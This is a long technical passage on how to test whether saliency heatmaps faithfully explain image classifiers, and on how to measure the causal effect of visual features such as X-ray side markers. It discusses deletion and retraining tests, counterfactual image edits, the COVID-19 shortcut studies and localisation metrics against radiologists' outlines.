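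An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a faithful heatmap makes the score rise early and the area under the score curve is large. Deletion and insertion can give conflicting results for the same heatmap because deletion is closer to a test of whether the top regions are necessary, while insertion is closer to a test of whether they are sufficient. In the earlier model where either the shadow or the marker is enough for a high score, deleting one of them changes nothing, but inserting one raises the score to 1.

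### Images unlike anything in the training data

The main objection to both tests is that the model never saw half-blank images in training, so its score may fall because the image looks unfamiliar, regardless of what the removed pixels showed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information, so most of the original fall came from the images looking unfamiliar.

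It helps to compare removing pixels in the heatmap's order with removing them in random order, because random removal also makes images strange. This control is incomplete because the heatmap's order may remove one solid block while the random order removes scattered dots, which makes the images strange in a different way.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues address this problem with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute a heatmap for every training and test image and replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on images containing the filler, a loss of accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information.

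On three large photo collections, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients ranked pixels no better than a random order. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the heatmaps of 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single heatmap.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues used five levels of removal and trained five networks at each level, for a total of 25 networks to test one heatmap method on one image collection. For this reason, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applies ROAR only to the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10.

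ROAR also tests a different model from the one that produced the heatmaps. Suppose the tuberculosis model relies on the marker, and its heatmaps correctly highlight it. ROAR erases the marker from every film and trains a new network, which learns to use the shadow instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so ROAR scores the heatmaps poorly even though they are correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a loss of information, and they measure several levels of removal to try to find the point where none of that information remains.

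"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" argues for retraining with an example that can also be read against that argument. The example uses generated data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label, and removes the other twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which the paper counts as an error of the deletion test. With retraining (ROAR), accuracy didn't fall until the informative four were removed. But the formula that generates the data adds the same noise, in different amounts, to all 16 features, so the best linear model uses the twelve as suppressors, to cancel noise in the other four. The fall without retraining was therefore a correct finding about the fitted model, which did depend on the twelve. ROAR measures which features carry information that a new model can't get elsewhere, which describes the data more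 than the model in use.

### Filling in from neighbouring pixels

ROAD, a later variant, is designed to make the removal less noticeable. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. The original model can score the result, so the test needs no retraining and takes little more computation than ordinary deletion.

Filling the missing pixels with an average of their neighbours may restore what the test was meant to remove. If the missing pixels are scattered over the shadow in the woman's lung, their neighbours still show it, so averaging largely brings it back. If they form one block, the shadow is gone, but the model might respond to the smooth patch in its place as if it were a faint shadow.

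The shape of the removed area strongly affects accuracy, even when the network is retrained. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of every image in a set of bird photographs without consulting any heatmap. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. A heatmap with large, solid patches therefore starts with an advantage over one with fine dots.

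Song and colleagues then blurred existing heatmaps and ran the tests again, in 81 combinations of image collection, heatmap type and level of removal. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of them and the ROAD result in 78, although some of the differences were small. The blurring software had no access to the model, so it can't have added information about the model. But blurring can average out noise and so make a rough estimate more accurate, which means this experiment doesn't quite prove that the better results were undeserved. The random rectangles are stronger evidence because they contain no information about the model. Grad-CAM maps, which are already smooth, showed no consistent gain from further blurring. Their smoothness probably explains some of their good results in such tests.

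### Masking patches inside a transformer

Attention masking can remove part of an image from a vision transformer's computation without any filler. It blocks information in a chosen patch from reaching the rest of the model, so the model computes its output as if the patch were not there. The test is quick, but it works only on transformers, removes only whole patches, and requires access to the model's internals.

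Masking also changes the question slightly, because it shows how the model would score a film with a gap where the shadow was, rather than a film with a black square there. If the model was trained only on complete films, a gap is unfamiliar too, though probably less disruptive than a black square.

### The breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared these ways of removing patches on one medical model. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts from a public competition, each labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They split the scans by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The model is a transformer that processes each scan slice by slice and then combines the slices.

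The model performed poorly, classifying 57% of the test scans correctly and recognising only 53% of the malignant cases. Its AUROC was 0.81 for malignant cases and 0.69 for each of the other two classes. Poolpol and colleagues reply that faithfulness concerns what a model does, whether or not the model is right. That is correct, but the same methods might not do best on a stronger model.

They tested seven heatmap methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout ignore the class. The other five use the gradient of a class score:

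- Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR combine attention weights with gradients in different ways.
- Grad-CAM works here on the transformer's patches instead of on the feature maps of a convolutional network.
- HiResCAM resembles Grad-CAM but multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell, without averaging the gradients first.

The researchers ran deletion tests on the five class-specific methods in steps of 5%, using four kinds of removal. Three replaced the removed pixels with "black", "white" or the lowest brightness in the scan itself, and the fourth used attention masking. After scaling, each scan had an average brightness of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The researchers set "black" to −10 and "white" to +10, both outside the range of any test scan. The table gives the average areas, where lower is better.

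| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 or 0.445 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

(The paper gives two different figures for GMAR with attention masking.)

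With black filler, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and random order 0.355, and their confidence intervals overlap. With attention masking, the same Grad-CAM heatmaps scored 0.336 and random order 0.512. Anyone who tested only with black filler would have concluded that none of the heatmaps was better than random order. All the black-filler scores are close to 1/3, the average for a three-class model that returns the same probabilities for every image. The black patches seem to have disrupted the model's predictions almost at once, so the order of removal hardly mattered.

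In Poolpol and colleagues' results, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout came first and second, or tied, in every column. HiResCAM came last of the five in every column, unless the higher GMAR figure is correct. The kind of removal changed how far the heatmaps stood out from random order. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the kind of removal. Masking worked, and so did filling with the scan's lowest brightness, which needs no access to the inside of the model. Filling separated Grad-CAM from random order by 0.153, compared with 0.176 for masking.

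The ranking of the methods changed more between deletion and insertion. With attention masking, Grad-CAM had the best insertion area (0.637, against 0.505 for random order), and HiResCAM moved up to third with 0.583. When the researchers counted only the first 30% of patches, gradient attention rollout did better than Grad-CAM on deletion.

Grad-CAM does well partly because its heatmaps are specific to the class being explained. To compare it fairly with methods that ignore the class, the researchers averaged its heatmaps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. Its deletion area (lower is better) rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than attention rollout (0.413) and last-layer attention (0.407). All three methods still did better than random order.

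### Whether different tests agree

A test on factory images shows more clearly how results depend on the filler. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tested four networks that classify defects on silicon wafers, each with its own heatmap method. When the removed pixels were set to zero, the background value in these images, a vision transformer with attention rollout had by far the best deletion area, 0.221, compared with 0.486 for a convolutional network with Grad-CAM. When the removed pixels were blurred instead, the convolutional network came first with 0.559 and the transformer came third with 0.693. Because each network used a different method, these results don't rank the methods on a single model.

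On ordinary photographs, the filler may matter less. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trends with black, blur, noise and other fillers. However, the ranking of methods varied between tests. A method called IIA had the best deletion results on two convolutional networks but came third on CDROP, which measures how well a heatmap shows why a model chose one class over another. Deletion doesn't measure this. If covering a shadow lowers the scores for tuberculosis and pneumonia equally, the region gets a good deletion result even though it doesn't explain why the model preferred tuberculosis.

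Elisha and colleagues take IIA's third place as a sign that CDROP is faulty, partly because IIA's heatmaps look focused. They propose new measures that rank IIA first. Three of the four researchers also developed IIA. The new measures may be better, but judging a test by whether it favours the expected heatmap is circular. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) go further in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, concluding that existing evaluations rest on unstated assumptions and don't allow a fair or meaningful comparison of heatmaps.

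A removal test should also rank heatmap methods similarly from one image to the next. Researchers measure this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) calculated alpha for removal tests of four methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, so the method with the best average was often not the best for a particular image. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first should be an equally good test, but it reversed the order of the methods and put the edge detector among the best.

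They used one small network and deleted single pixels, and they say their figures may not hold elsewhere. A different kind of test, from *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024), did better. It joins four photographs into a square, two of them from the class to be explained, and measures how much of a heatmap's positive score falls on those two. For a 50-layer network, alpha was 0.88 on squares of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on a wide range of classes. For a smaller network it stayed below 0.6. This test avoids fillers, but it only shows whether the positive score falls in the right photographs, so a map that marked a single pixel in one of them would get a perfect result. Fresz and colleagues also derived several measures from the same squares. These mostly ranked the methods differently, and no method did well on all of them.

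### Stability under small changes and retraining

If a radiographer tilts a film by a few degrees and the diagnosis stays the same, the officer would expect the red patch to stay on the same part of the lung. The wafer study compared heatmaps before and after rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 3 pixels and faint noise. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for maps that don't overlap. The averages were high, from 0.83 to 0.89, but similarity dropped to about 0 for a group of images, mostly wafers without defects, for which Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks returned an empty map.

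A heatmap can be very stable because it hardly responds to the image, so high stability alone doesn't show that the map is faithful. On one of the convolutional networks, Grad-CAM marked nearly the same spot in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the defect. A faithful map has to move when the defect moves, but this measure counts that movement as instability. Poolpol and colleagues also cite work that deliberately changed heatmaps using alterations too small to see.

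Retraining could also change the heatmaps, and a vendor may update its model every few months. The wafer study trained each network three times from different random starting points. The average deletion areas varied little (a standard deviation below 0.02), and the four pairs of network and method kept the same order each time. The average quality of the heatmaps therefore stayed about the same, but the heatmap of a particular wafer may still have changed a lot. A changed map could even be correct, if the new network had learned to use another feature.

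### What a good removal score supports

Suppose the vendor of the tuberculosis software tests its heatmaps on several hundred chest X-rays, using a filler that doesn't itself disrupt the model's output too much, and reports a deletion area of 0.34 for the heatmap order and 0.51 for random order. This is evidence for the dependence claim as a generalisation. On similar X-rays, the regions that the heatmaps rank highly affect the model's score more, on average, than randomly chosen regions.

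The officer needs to know about one film, and the score for a single image can be far from the average. In the wafer study, the transformer's mean deletion area was 0.211, with a standard deviation of 0.233 across images. The mean was 0.073 for defects at the centre of the wafer and 0.348 for scratches. A screening model's heatmaps could likewise be faithful for large lung cavities and poor for faint shadows like the woman's.

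The vendor could run the deletion test on her film alone. If the score fell sharply as soon as the software removed the red patch, the officer would have good evidence that the output depends on something in that patch. But, as when the technician covered the patch, the test would not show whether the model had responded to the shadow or to the letter R.

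## Testing causal influence by changing visual features

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap can't separate visual features that share the same pixels, because it only scores pixels. If a red patch covered only the letter R, the model could be responding to the letter's shape, brightness, sharp edges or position on the film. Similarly, if the patch covered the shadow in the woman's lung, the model could be responding to the shadow's density, texture or outline.

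Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, built a simple case of this. Each image contains one bar, red or green and horizontal or vertical, and a network learns to report the bar's direction. A heatmap that marks the bar can't show whether the network used colour or direction, because both occupy the same pixels. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green, so the network could have used colour as a shortcut. When the researchers changed only the colour of the bars in the test images, the predictions stayed the same, which means the network ignored colour. TCAV, which tests for a concept the user names, still gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0. The researchers suspect that the correlation between colour and direction caused this error.

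In *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, Parafita and Vitrià (2019) examine the influence of named features instead of pixels. In their example, a model guesses a person's sex from a photograph of the face, and they ask how it would have classified a particular woman if she had had a beard.

### The average effect of a feature

To answer such a question for a whole set of images, an auditor needs two versions of each one, with and without the feature. The average effect is the mean model score with the feature minus the mean score without it, with everything else fixed:

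$$\text{average effect} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( f(x_i^{\text{with}}) - f(x_i^{\text{without}}) \Big)$$

Goyal and colleagues call the corresponding quantity the causal concept effect. Their definition requires an intervention, which means setting the feature rather than selecting images that already have it. Comparing the average scores of existing films with and without the marker would not be enough, because films from a hospital with many tuberculosis patients differ from other films in much more than the marker.

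Suppose the vendor of the screening software has 200 films from other clinics. On each one, a technician replaces the marker with one copied from the hospital that supplied most of the tuberculosis images in the training set. The model scores every film before and after. The score rises by 0.12 on average, and the standard deviation of the 200 changes is 0.30. The 95% interval for the average effect is

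$$0.12 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.12 \pm 0.04$$

or about 0.08 to 0.16. The interval excludes 0, so the luck of which films the vendor picked is an unlikely explanation for the rise. With only 50 films it would run from 0.04 to 0.20.

The calculation uses the standard deviation of the changes, not of the scores, because scores differ widely between patients and pairing removes those differences. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) used the image editor Nano Banana to add a small calcified granuloma, a hardened nodule, to normal chest X-rays. The mean probability of "normal" fell from 0.754 (95% interval 0.727 to 0.781) to 0.721 (0.693 to 0.748). The intervals overlap, but both means come from the same patients, so the overlap is not evidence that the fall was due to chance. An interval for the mean change per X-ray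 would test whether it was.

### Control edits

An edit always changes more than the intended feature. Pasting in a marker can leave a seam, a block with different noise, or a slight change in brightness, and the model may respond to these instead of to the letter. The technician therefore also needs to copy a block of the same size from the same source film to a part of the image with no marker, and have the model score the result.

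Suppose these control edits raise the score by 0.10 on average. Most of the original 0.12 increase then came from the pasting, and the marker accounts for only 0.02. If the standard deviation of the 200 differences between the two edits is 0.25, the interval for the marker's own effect runs from about −0.01 to 0.05.

A control works only if it goes through the same processing as the edit being tested. In the granuloma study, the researchers didn't edit the films with pneumonia, so the model was bound to return the same scores for them, and their mean probability of "normal" stayed at 0.188. This result can't show whether the editing had side effects.

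An edit elsewhere in the image can also change genuine evidence if the copied block lands on the lung. A null edit avoids this by repeating the editing steps without changing the feature, for example by cutting out the marker and pasting the same one back. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compares the effect of each suspected feature with the effects of null edits and keeps the least favourable of the resulting p-values.

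### Filling in a region realistically

To remove a feature, the technician has to put something in its place. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, use a generative model, which has learned from many images what usually appears in a given setting. It looks at the rest of the image and proposes contents for the gap. In principle, the classifier's output without the region is then an average over all the plausible contents:

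$$p(c \mid x_{\text{rest}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x'_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\text{rest}})} \big[\, p(c \mid x'_r,\, x_{\text{rest}}) \,\big]$$

Here $x'_r$ is one proposed filling and $c$ is the class. In practice, software samples a limited number of fillings. The altered images look much more realistic than images with a grey or blurred patch, so a fall in the score is less likely to result from unfamiliar input.

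However, a realistic filling may still contain the feature. If the rest of the woman's lung shows signs of tuberculosis, a good generative model may put another shadow in the gap, because that is what usually appears there. Someone who knows chest X-rays has to check the fillings before anyone interprets the scores. Filling in a region also replaces everything in it at once, so the technician has to change the style of the letter alone to find out whether the style matters or just the letter's presence.

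### Generating counterfactual images

Some features, such as a patient's age or the sharpness of a film, are spread over the whole image, so nobody can cut them out. A generative model can produce a counterfactual image instead. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, follow a standard procedure with three steps:

1. Infer from the film whatever the named features do not account for, such as the particular shape of this patient's ribs.
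2. Change one of the named features.
3. Generate the film again from the changed feature and the inferred remainder.

The researchers test the generator by requesting no change, which should return the same image, and by making a change and reversing it. Separate classifiers then check whether the intended feature changed and the others stayed the same. In one test, the researchers changed the view (the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest). The view classifier detected the new view in 99.6% of the images, but the classifier for effusion (fluid around the lung) detected the original effusion status in only 72.6%. Some of these mismatches may be errors by the effusion classifier. Still, an auditor who used such images to measure how the view affects an effusion model couldn't be sure that only the view had changed.

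Researchers also use "counterfactual" for an image found by searching for a small change that flips the model's output. Parafita and Vitrià point out that this search starts from the desired output rather than intervening on a feature. Some of the changes it makes may matter only because they make the real cause more likely to appear. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses only the classifier to work out what would turn a "healthy" image into a "diseased" one, which avoids a separate generator with its own biases. The result shows what the classifier treats as disease, which may differ from what the disease looks like.

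A generator that turns images of one class into another usually changes many things at once. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) separate these changes by copying parts of the real image back into the generated one. They use a heatmap to choose the parts, then measure how far the classifier's score recovers to see how much those parts matter. The researchers keep only the generated images that the classifier assigns to the new class with a score of at least 0.8. This is reasonable for comparing heatmap methods, but an average effect computed from those images would be too large because the selection leaves out cases where the change made little difference.

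### The COVID-19 X-ray study

In a study published in 2021, DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps, generated images, manual edits and outside data to examine the same set of models, which detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many groups had by then reported accurate detectors, but most had published instructions for building a model rather than the model itself, so the researchers designed a typical one and varied it. They audited hundreds of versions, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Their results therefore concern close copies of the reported detectors, not the originals.

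The researchers computed the heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a form of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference images, here X-rays without COVID-19. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, which suggested that the models might be using real signs of disease. They also frequently highlighted side markers, as well as arrows and other annotations that occurred only in the collection of positive images. In one positive film, the heatmap was strongest in the bottom corners, outside the lungs. In another, only the diaphragm stood out. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in these places, and the researchers suspected that the models were picking up differences in how the two sources had positioned their patients.

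Next, they trained a CycleGAN, a pair of image generators. One generator makes negative films resemble those in the positive collection, and the other does the reverse. The pair is trained so that a film passed through both comes back unchanged. The generators made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but they also frequently added or removed markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered films to the new class, so the researchers conclude that the generators had changed most of the features the classifiers used. That is plausible, but the test does not identify those features, because the generators changed lungs and markers together. The generators also learned from the collections of films, so their changes show how the collections differ, including in ways the classifier may not use.

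The researchers isolated one feature by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative film, then measured the change in log odds, where the odds are $p/(1-p)$. In the pair they illustrate, the positive film's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds of COVID-19 by about 280. The negative film's log odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The published p-values imply that none of these lowered the positive film's log odds more than the marker did, and that only four raised the negative film's more. In another test, they moved the shoulders of a negative film up to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive collection, and the log odds rose by 6.57. These figures come from individual films, so they show that a marker can have a very large effect on these models but don't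 give its average effect.

Outside data provided a test that required no image editing. In X-rays from a new source, the marker styles and other quirks of the training data no longer correlate with the diagnosis, so a model that relied on them does worse. The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish X-rays, where positive and negative cases came from more similar sources, also did much worse on the original collections.

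The researchers checked several other possible causes of the drop in performance. Simpler networks' performance dropped as much, so network size did not explain it. The outside collection also included patients who had tested positive but whose films might show no signs of the disease. Counting only films on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not close the gap, which left shortcuts as the best explanation.

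DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. Their argument is strong for the half of the performance that disappeared on outside data. For the other half, they show that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view in both collections. The COVID-19 models could therefore have used these features as shortcuts, but this result does not show that they did.

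### Shortcuts without a location

Later work on the same kind of data found shortcuts that no heatmap could locate. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, examined contrast and sharpness, which vary with the X-ray machine and its software. They randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays into two groups, altered the contrast or sharpness of one group, and trained networks to tell the groups apart. Because none of the X-rays showed disease, these "detectives" could learn only the alteration.

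The researchers then ran the detectives on COVID-19 collections. If a detective can separate positive from negative films, the two groups differ in contrast or sharpness, and a model could use that difference. On COVIDx, a public collection, the AUROC was 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three other collections, the AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to guessing. A COVID-19 model trained on COVIDx reached an AUROC of 1.00 on test films from the same collection but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three. Another model was trained on films from Henry Ford Health, where positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals and the same months. It scored 0.78 on Henry Ford films and 0.75 to 0.79 on films from other collections.

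Compared with the COVIDx model, the Henry Ford model scored worse on its own test films but far better everywhere else. This doesn't prove that contrast and sharpness caused the COVIDx model's performance to collapse, since COVIDx may contain other shortcuts. Adjusting the contrast of the same films and rerunning the COVIDx model on them would directly measure how much it relies on contrast.

### Adding disease with a diffusion model

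Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can now add signs of a disease to a real X-ray from a short text prompt. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) started with chest X-rays without abnormal findings and made six edited versions of each, adding one condition per version. They ran four publicly available classifiers on the original and edited X-rays. To compare the classifiers, they converted each score to a percentile among that classifier's scores for the whole collection.

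All four models changed their scores for conditions that the researchers hadn't asked the editor to add. Ark+ was the least affected model overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the tested conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues interpret this as shortcut learning, in which models use any sign of illness as evidence for every illness.

That may well be right, but the edited films often showed more than the researchers had requested. Two readers examined 800 of them and judged 93% realistic. For the six conditions used in the test, they found the requested condition in 89% to 99% of cases. They also found an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of films for most prompts for other conditions, and in 92% when the prompt was for fluid in the lungs. A higher score for "enlarged heart" was therefore often correct. The researchers allow for this by comparing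 the models' scores with how often the readers saw each pair of conditions together.

Traces of the editing are harder to rule out. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the real and generated films compared in the test may differ in ways nobody can see. RoentMod reuses the weights of an earlier generator, RoentGen. When Zhang and colleagues ran their contrast detective on RoentGen images made from text alone, it separated them from real X-rays almost perfectly, with the equivalent of an AUROC of 0.95. Edited films start from a real one, so their traces may be weaker. But two of the four classifiers tended to report fluid in the lungs on edited films regardless of the condition named in the prompt. Either a shared trace or a general "sick patient" shortcut would produce this pattern. To distinguish the two, the researchers could compare each edited film with a version that RoentMod had processed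 without adding a disease.

### When features change together

Even a careful edit to one visual feature can change others. *Peel, Don't Whack* tested whether a classifier responded to the presence of a man in the picture and found a statistically significant effect (p = 0.003). But an audit of the edited pictures found that 11 of 33 also had a different hair colour or showed a different person, so the finding was dropped from the results. In a set of car pictures, removing the background also repainted another object in the scene, and the test could not separate the effects of the two changes.

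Such errors are most serious when the generator has learned the shortcut it is supposed to test. Goyal and colleagues describe a generator that adds a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle, because the two usually appear together in its training images. They train their generator on the same data as the classifier, which makes this problem likely unless the data are balanced. If the screening vendor did the same, the generator might draw the hospital's marker every time it added a tuberculosis shadow. The score would rise, and the vendor would attribute the rise to the shadow even if the marker had caused it. Training the generator on films from elsewhere or repeating a few edits by hand reduces the risk.

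Generated films can also introduce new shortcuts. Cooke and colleagues retrained a classifier on a mixture of real and edited films, which largely removed the unwanted responses. But each edited film had only one added condition, and the new model tended to score a condition too low when another was present.

### Averages and individual people

An average effect describes a set of images, and the effects on individual images can differ from it. *CEBaB* (2022), which deals with language models, defines the effect on an individual input separately. In the vendor's test, the average change was 0.12 and the standard deviation was 0.30. If the changes followed a bell curve, the new marker would have lowered the score on about a third of the films. The average effect can even be 0 when every score changes, as when a marker raises half the scores by 0.4 and lowers the other half by 0.4.

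The officer therefore can't conclude from the vendor's figure that the marker raised this woman's score. To test this, the technician has to swap the marker on her film, preferably using markers from several clinics and including control edits, because the result of a single swap may be due to something unusual about the replacement marker.

### Causes of the score and causes in the world

Suppose the technician does this and the score barely moves, but retouching the shadow to look like healthy lung lowers it from 0.71 to 0.20. If control edits have no such effect, the shadow caused the high score. The edits don't show whether tuberculosis caused the shadow, because an old scar or another infection could look the same. Finding out how often such a shadow means tuberculosis requires comparing films with sputum tests from many people.

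Researchers also disagree about what should stay fixed in an edit. Goyal and colleagues change one feature and keep all the others fixed, while Parafita and Vitrià would also change whatever depends on that feature. Erasing a chest drain from an X-ray while leaving the lung alone tests whether the model uses the drain. How the X-ray would have looked if the patient had never received a drain is a medical question. The lung might have stayed collapsed, so answering it requires knowledge of how the disease develops.

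Xing and colleagues are explicit that changing a patient's age or sex with their generator shows only what the film would look like if, for example, the patient were older. The change does not represent anything that could be done to the patient.

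## Agreement between heatmaps and expert outlines

If a radiologist outlined the shadow in the woman's lung, much of the red patch would probably fall inside the outline, and many people would conclude that the model relied on the shadow. *Is our attention misplaced?* (2026) makes a similar inference about four classifiers, a transformer and a convolutional network for chest X-rays and another such pair for mammograms. The image regions that influenced the classifiers' outputs agreed with radiologists' annotations by 88% to 97%, and the transformer agreed more closely on both kinds of image. The paper concludes that attention is "not misplaced".

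Localisation scores like these measure how well a heatmap matches an expert's outline of the disease. They support a conclusion about the model only if the heatmap faithfully shows what the model used. A heatmap can also score well by luck or because the disease usually appears in the same place.

### Three measures and their chance levels

In the formulas below, $M$ is the set of pixels inside the expert's outline, $B$ is the set of all pixels in the body part, and $|M|$ and $|B|$ are their areas.

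Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap. The software keeps the pixels of the heatmap that exceed a threshold, which gives a region $H$, and computes

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|}$$

The intersection over union (IoU) is 1 if the two regions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. If a heatmap marks a random share $h$ of the body part's pixels and the lesion covers a share $m$, the IoU is about $hm/(h + m - hm)$. With $h$ at 10%, chance gives an IoU of 0.03 for a lesion that covers 4% of the chest and 0.08 for an enlarged heart that covers 25%. A map that coloured the entire chest would score 0.25 for the heart.

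A well-placed map can have a low IoU because of its size. For example, a red patch that covers the whole lesion but has four times its area scores 0.25. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own radiology model, says overlap measures are unsuitable for attention maps, because a model can attend to the right region without its map tracing the lesion's edge. The objection is fair for maps with a coarse grid.

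The report gives a hit rate instead. The usual version, also called the pointing game, is the share of images in which the map's highest value falls inside the outline. A random pixel hits with probability $|M|/|B|$. Some studies also accept near misses, which raises the chance level. For a round lesion 2 centimetres across in a breast with an area of 159 square centimetres, accepting pixels up to 5 millimetres outside the lesion raises it from 2% to 4.4%.

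The third measure is the share of the total heat that lies inside the outline:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} S_i}{\sum_{i \in B} S_i}$$

Here $S_i$ is the attribution score of pixel $i$, with negative scores set to zero. A uniform map has a share of $|M|/|B|$. A share of 20% is therefore worse than chance for a heart that covers a quarter of the chest, but very good for a nodule that covers 1%.

### Maps of typical positions

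These chance levels rest on the assumption that a lesion is equally likely to be anywhere, but many diseases are more common in certain places. Suppose 100 films have outlined tuberculosis shadows, each covering 3% of the lungs, and 45 of the outlines include the same point near the top of the right lung. Software that put a red dot at that point on every film, without analysing any of them, would have a hit rate of 45%, compared with 3% for a random pixel. Similarly, a template made by averaging the outlines of past patients can do well on the other two measures.

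*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) cites a coronary calcium study, *The metric, not the model* (Bathineni and colleagues), as evidence that a map of typical lesion locations can outscore trained classifiers. An evaluator can check for this by scoring a template built from other patients' outlines, or by scoring each heatmap against a different patient's outline. If a heatmap matches the other patient's outline as well as the correct one, it reflects typical anatomy rather than the patient's disease.

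### Heatmaps and radiologists on chest X-rays

*Assessing the trustworthiness of saliency maps for localizing abnormalities in medical imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) tested eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung. All eight located the disease less well than networks trained specifically to locate it.

Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared heatmaps with radiologists' outlines in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They applied seven saliency methods to networks that detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lung. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own to show how closely experts agree. To exclude the networks' classification errors from the comparison, the researchers used only X-rays where both the heatmap and the reference marked a region for the finding.

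Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods. According to the study's preprint, its IoU was on average 24% lower than the three radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. For lung lesions, its IoU was 76% lower and its hit rate 66% lower. But for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than twice the radiologists'. Perhaps experts draw the blurred edges of consolidation so differently that one expert's outline is a poor standard for judging another's.

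The networks recognised support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well (AUROC 0.97), but the peak of the heatmap fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Either the map was too coarse to mark a thin tube, or the network recognised the devices by something else. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the heatmap method causes poor localisation.

Grad-CAM also did worse on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Chance explains part of the effect of size, since the IoU expected by chance rises with the size of the lesion. But chance is unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was also larger for small findings, and both were scored on the same lesions.

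Later work on vision-language models supports the finding about size. *XBench* (2025) tested seven of them and found reasonable localisation for large, well-defined diseases but much worse results for small or diffuse ones. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) partly separates errors in the heatmap from errors in the model. It keeps only cases where editing the image shows that the model's answer depended on the expert-marked region, so if a map misses that region, the error is probably in the map rather than in the model. In its examples of a small nodule, the maps for every model it compares spread over the lung.

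### Vision-language models and the IIIT Hyderabad study

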